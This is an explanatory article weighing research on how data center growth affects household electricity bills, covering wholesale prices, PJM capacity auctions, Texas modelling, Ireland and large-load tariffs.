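A bill has four main parts. The first is energy, the electricity itself. Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises, and in most wholesale markets the last plant they need sets the price for everyone. If a data center's demand makes operators turn to a more expensive plant, the price rises for all the electricity sold in that hour.

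Power plants receive capacity payments for being available, whether or not they run. Some regions buy this availability through a capacity market, an auction held before the year it covers. The price can rise quickly when there are few spare plants.

Transmission charges pay for high-voltage lines, and distribution charges pay for local poles and wires. A line costs about the same however much of its capacity is used, so a new customer who uses spare capacity lowers everyone else's share of the cost. But a customer who needs a new line raises what everyone else pays, unless that customer covers the cost of the line. Large data centers often connect directly to the high-voltage network, so they affect transmission charges more than distribution charges.

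### Opposite results at the same 5% share

An imaginary utility sells 19 TWh a year at an average of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Fixed costs such as wires and power plants account for 8 cents of that, or $1.52 billion a year, and wholesale energy accounts for the other 4 cents. A data center then opens and uses 1 TWh a year, 5% of the new total.

If the grid has spare capacity, fixed costs stay the same and the energy price rises by 1%. On a tight grid, the utility has to spend another $160 million a year on lines and plants, and the energy price rises by 12%. In the last column the grid is just as tight, but the data center pays the $160 million itself.

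| | Spare capacity | Tight grid | Tight grid, data center pays for upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs per kWh | 7.60¢ | 8.40¢ | 7.60¢ |
| Energy per kWh | 4.04¢ | 4.48¢ | 4.48¢ |
| Average rate | 11.64¢ | 12.88¢ | 12.08¢ |
| Yearly change for a home using 10,000 kWh | −$36 | +$88 | +$8 |

Even when the data center pays for every upgrade, the household pays slightly more, because the energy price has gone up.

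Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, give the general rule. If new data centers add no fixed costs at all, other customers' bills can fall only if

s ≥ (1 + d) ÷ (1 + d + η)

Here s is the share of the bill that covers fixed costs, d is the fraction by which data centers increase electricity use, and η is the supply elasticity, the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises 1%. Elasticity is high when cheap plants stand idle and low when they are all running. In the example, s is 67%. With spare capacity, η is about 5.3 and the rule requires a fixed share of only 17%. On the tight grid, η is 0.44 and the rule requires 71%, so the bill rises.

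Kay and colleagues calculate that fixed costs would have to make up at least 56% of the bill in the median US market, and more than 80% in many markets. American households paid an average of about 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, while wholesale energy cost roughly 3 to 5 cents in most regions. Fixed costs therefore commonly make up 70% or 80% of the bill, and many places would meet the requirement if data centers added no fixed costs. Much of the disagreement about bills is over how much data centers add to fixed costs.

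### Retail prices up to 2024

Berkeley Lab published a study of US electricity prices in October 2025 with help from the consulting firm Brattle. According to Brattle (2025), average retail prices had kept pace with inflation in recent years, and electricity's share of household spending had fallen. Prices also tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew. This could be because new customers share the fixed costs, or because companies choose to build where power is cheap. Wiser (2025) concluded in a December presentation, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, that the effect of data centers "could go either way".

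In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to determine whether data centers cause changes in electricity prices or the two merely coincide. They used an instrumental variable, which is something that influences where data centers go but has no other connection to electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947, because fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways and data centers need fiber. The researchers argue that, once they adjust for population and economic output, the old highway plans should affect today's electricity prices only by attracting data centers.

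Researchers found that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%. From this they calculated that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 cut the average household's rates by 6%.

The 6% fall is probably an overestimate. It combines the last five years' growth with an effect estimated from 2015–2024 data, but when Watten and colleagues used only 2019–2024 data, the effect was half as large. With that smaller effect, the same growth gives a fall of 2.7%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 5%. In their comparisons without the highway data, the effect was close to zero.

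The mechanism also can't easily explain a 6% fall. Data centers' consumption more than doubled in those five years, to 4.5% of US electricity, so it added between 2% and 3% to national sales. Even if every utility cost were fixed, spreading the same costs over 3% more electricity would lower the average rate by only about 3%. Households may have gained more than businesses, and new power plants may have been cheaper than old ones, but both effects would have to be large to explain the rest of the fall.

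The 1947 highway plan never changes, so the researchers couldn't remove every lasting difference between states and instead compared states within each of 16 regions. States with long highways may also have cheap land and good sites for wind farms, which could lower electricity prices even if data centers had no effect.

The study is still good evidence that data centers did not push up household rates across the country before 2025. Virginia, where they used more than 20% of the electricity, had rate increases close to the average. California had few new data centers relative to its demand, yet its average prices rose by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs. The technology industry group NetChoice overstated the findings when it announced in *New Study Confirms What We've Been Saying* that data centers "are lowering your electric bill", because the study's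 data end in 2024.

A county-level study that used a similar method, *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It predicted data center growth from the historical routes and access points of fiber networks, combined with the growth of large facilities abroad. It found more jobs and higher wages in counties that gained data centers and, later, higher electricity prices. A state average could hide price increases in a few counties. But one utility often charges the same rates across several counties, which makes local price effects hard to measure.

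### Wholesale prices

Kay and colleagues instead simulated the power plants. For every hour from 2021 to late 2025, their model calculated the cheapest combination of fossil-fuel plants that could meet demand in each region, with and without data centers. They tried several rates of use for the data centers.

Existing data centers have raised wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% on average. By the third quarter of 2025, the increase was between $0.50 and $2 per megawatt-hour, or $5 to $20 a year for a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. In the region that includes Virginia and the Carolinas, it was about $5 per megawatt-hour in the middle scenarios, or $50 a year for the same home. In one of those scenarios, wholesale buyers nationwide paid an extra $34.4 billion from 2021 on, including $12.6 billion in additional profit for power plant owners.

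This doesn't contradict Watten and colleagues. Wholesale prices make up perhaps a quarter of a household's bill, so a 2% to 6% rise in them adds at most about 1.5% to the total, and spreading fixed costs could offset that. The model also assumes that each region meets its own data centers' demand, which probably overstates the effect in regions that could have imported more.

The offset will be harder to achieve if construction continues as planned. Kay and colleagues project that by 2028 data centers could raise wholesale prices by 20% if construction is moderate, and by 50% if developers build everything they have proposed and run it at high utilization. They consider the higher case very unlikely.

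In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled 371 announced projects in Texas, totaling 38.9 GW by 2030. In their main case, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May through October, or $98 more for a home that uses 6,000 kilowatt-hours in those months. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather is used, and these estimates assume that developers build all 38.9 GW.

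### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Its capacity auctions are the clearest US case of data centers raising other customers' costs. The prices below come from *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey's utility regulator.

| Delivery year, June to May | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
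| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

A home that draws 2 kilowatts when the grid peaks would have cost its supplier about $1.80 a month at the first price and $20 at the last. Temporary caps held down the last three prices. According to Utility Dive, PJM's independent market monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in the first two auctions where it applied.

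The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, measures the cost of data centers by recalculating each auction without them. In July, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reported that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction's cost, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four. Divided evenly among everyone in the region, $29.4 billion is about $110 per person per year for four years, although businesses pay part of it directly.

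These amounts include data centers that don't exist yet. PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts, so households can pay for a project years before it uses any electricity, even if the developer later abandons it. Bills can therefore rise while data centers' share of electricity stays the same. In November the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs.

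Other analysts blame PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The firm sells its own reconstruction of that model, so it has an interest in finding fault with PJM's. Its estimate and the monitor's could both be right, because in an auction this tight, either a few gigawatts less demand or a few gigawatts more supply would have lowered the price. The two estimates can therefore attribute some of the same dollars to different causes.

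High prices are meant to attract new power plants but have so far attracted few. PJM (2026) reported that the July auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of what the grid needs for reliability. Only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity won contracts, according to Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*, while forecast demand rose by about 2,000 megawatts, mostly because of data centers. New Jersey's regulator says investors hesitate because they don't know how many data centers will come or how PJM will change its rules.

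Capacity is only part of the wholesale bill. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reported in August that total wholesale costs had risen 46% so far that year, to $56.7 billion. Data centers' 9% share comes to $5.1 billion, while the increase was about $18 billion. Even if their entire share was new in 2026, most of the increase had other causes. The monitor's separate 46% figure for data centers applies to capacity auctions, not to electricity bills.

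### The Irish dispute

Irish data centers use 23% of the country's electricity, so their effect on bills should be easier to find there, but the public argument has mostly been about their benefits. The Irish government commissioned a study from the accounting firm KPMG. Fearon and colleagues argue that the study credits data centers with economic activity that began long before they arrived, and that it exaggerates how far the rest of the economy depends on them.

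Fearon and colleagues count "inflated household bills" among the costs, but their summary of key findings gives no amount, so it doesn't establish whether or how much data centers have raised bills. The summary mostly covers water, emissions, jobs and the roughly 50,000 homes that Ireland could have built with the money invested in data centers from 2019 to 2024.

From 2010 to 2022, Irish network charges shifted about €50 million a year in costs from large electricity users to households, or roughly €25 per household. The government had introduced the arrangement to help employers after the financial crisis, and factories benefited as well as data centers. The shift resulted from this political decision, not from data centers' growing share of demand.

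### Why the answers differ

Most of these estimates are easier to compare in dollars for the same home, which uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and draws 2 kilowatts at the grid's peak. The Texas row covers 6,000 kilowatt-hours used from May to October.

| Estimate | Period | Part of the bill | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues, effect from 2015–24 | Growth in 2019–24 | Whole bill | −$92 |
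| Watten and colleagues, effect from 2019–24 | Growth in 2019–24 | Whole bill | −$45 |
| Kay and colleagues, national | Late 2025 | Energy | +$5 to +$20 |
| Kay and colleagues, Virginia and Carolinas | 2024–25 | Energy | +$50 |
| PJM's monitor | 2028/29 | Capacity | +$90 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Texas | 2030 | Energy and transmission | +$98 |

Estimates for later periods are worse for households. PJM's ninefold increase in capacity prices took effect in June 2025, five months after Watten and colleagues' data ends. They warn that equipment shortages and higher tariffs on solar panels could reverse their result. Goldman Sachs expects AI infrastructure to raise electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and by another 3% by 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

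Other causes of rate increases also make data centers' effect hard to see on a bill. US electricity rates rose 5.2% a year from 2021 to 2024, a little less than the 5.8% rise in core consumer prices. Natural gas became much more expensive in 2022, and utilities' capital spending on local networks grew by roughly half between 2019 and 2023. A family whose bill rose in those years could easily have blamed a nearby data center when most of the increase came from fuel, storms or general inflation, and that belief may affect public opposition as much as the real cause does.

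### Do costs jump at a particular share?

None of these studies finds that bills jump when data centers reach 5% of electricity use, or any other share. In the formula from Kay and colleagues, the data center share hardly matters. With the elasticity η at 1, the fixed-cost share needed for bills to fall is 51.0% when data centers add 4% to demand and 51.5% when they add 6%. The elasticity has a larger effect. Lowering it from 1 to 0.25 raises the required fixed-cost share from 51% to 81%. The elasticity depends on how many cheap plants are idle, which can change between spring and summer. Kay and colleagues found that data centers raised generation costs more in spring and fall, when many plants close for maintenance, than in summer.

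Texas and Virginia also differ in the way the formula predicts. Texas had the second-largest concentration of data centers in the study, but they raised wholesale prices there by less than $1 per megawatt-hour. Kay and colleagues attribute this to the state building new supply quickly.

Location matters even within Texas. Zhou and colleagues added the same 5 GW of demand at six places in their model, without building anything new to serve it. In Houston, 34.5 GWh of demand went unmet over the season. At Childress, a small town in the north of the state, the figure was more than 500 times as high. Adding 0.5 GW at Childress, less than 1% of the state's average demand, left more demand unmet than adding 5 GW in Houston.

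They also tested how wholesale costs change as more of the announced projects open. Wholesale prices add 0.67 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs if a quarter of the 38.9 GW opens, 0.71 cents if half does, 0.76 cents if three-quarters does, and 1.12 cents if all of it does. Costs rise unevenly, but opening even a quarter would put data centers at roughly 14% of Texas electricity, far above the claimed 5% threshold.

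The PJM auctions come closest to a real jump, with the price rising ninefold in a single year. The jump came when spare capacity ran out, and a region with the same data center share but more spare plants would have avoided it. The speed of growth also matters, because developers can build a data center in two or three years, while a new power plant or transmission line often takes much longer. Fast growth therefore uses up spare capacity before anyone can replace it.

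### Who pays for the grid

State regulators hold proceedings called rate cases to divide a utility's reported costs among households, businesses and industry, usually according to how much electricity each group uses and how much it draws at peak times. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains how this can shift data centers' costs to other customers. Utilities build lines before the demand arrives, and the data center may then open late, open at half its planned size or move elsewhere. New equipment also costs more than the old equipment that current rates are based on.

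Many states have responded with special tariffs for very large customers. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required new data centers above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserved, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. Requests for connections in the area then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 gigawatts, which suggests that many had been speculative. Virginia's regulator approved similar minimum payments for Dominion's largest customers, starting in 2027. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have also sought minimum bills or long-term contracts, according to Watten and colleagues. Maryland passed a law in 2025 that requires utilities to propose separate rates for the largest users.

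These tariffs protect households well against the risk of paying for lines nobody uses. They do much less to limit energy and capacity prices, which accounted for most of the increase in the Texas model and all of the monitor's $29.4 billion. Even if a state in PJM writes an excellent tariff, data centers in a neighboring state can still raise its residents' capacity charges. PJM has proposed a "backstop" auction to buy the missing capacity, but PJM says the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

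New power plants would address market prices more directly. When Zhou and colleagues allowed gas plants beside the data centers, the price increase for Texas households fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour. Exempting data centers from shared transmission charges instead raised it to 1.87 cents.

In March 2026 the White House issued a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, signed by seven large technology companies. NetChoice describes it as an assurance that data centers will not raise consumers' bills. Critics rightly object that nobody can enforce it, since a pledge has no legal force in a rate case. State regulators set retail rates, federal regulators oversee wholesale markets, and the pledge doesn't cover developers that didn't sign. It would also be hard to tell whether a company had kept its word. Anyone can check whether it paid for a substation, but its effect on a regional energy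 price has to be estimated with a model like the ones described here, and the company could dispute the assumptions. Kay and colleagues conclude that paying for network upgrades may not be enough to keep other customers' rates from rising, and that data centers might have to make additional payments.
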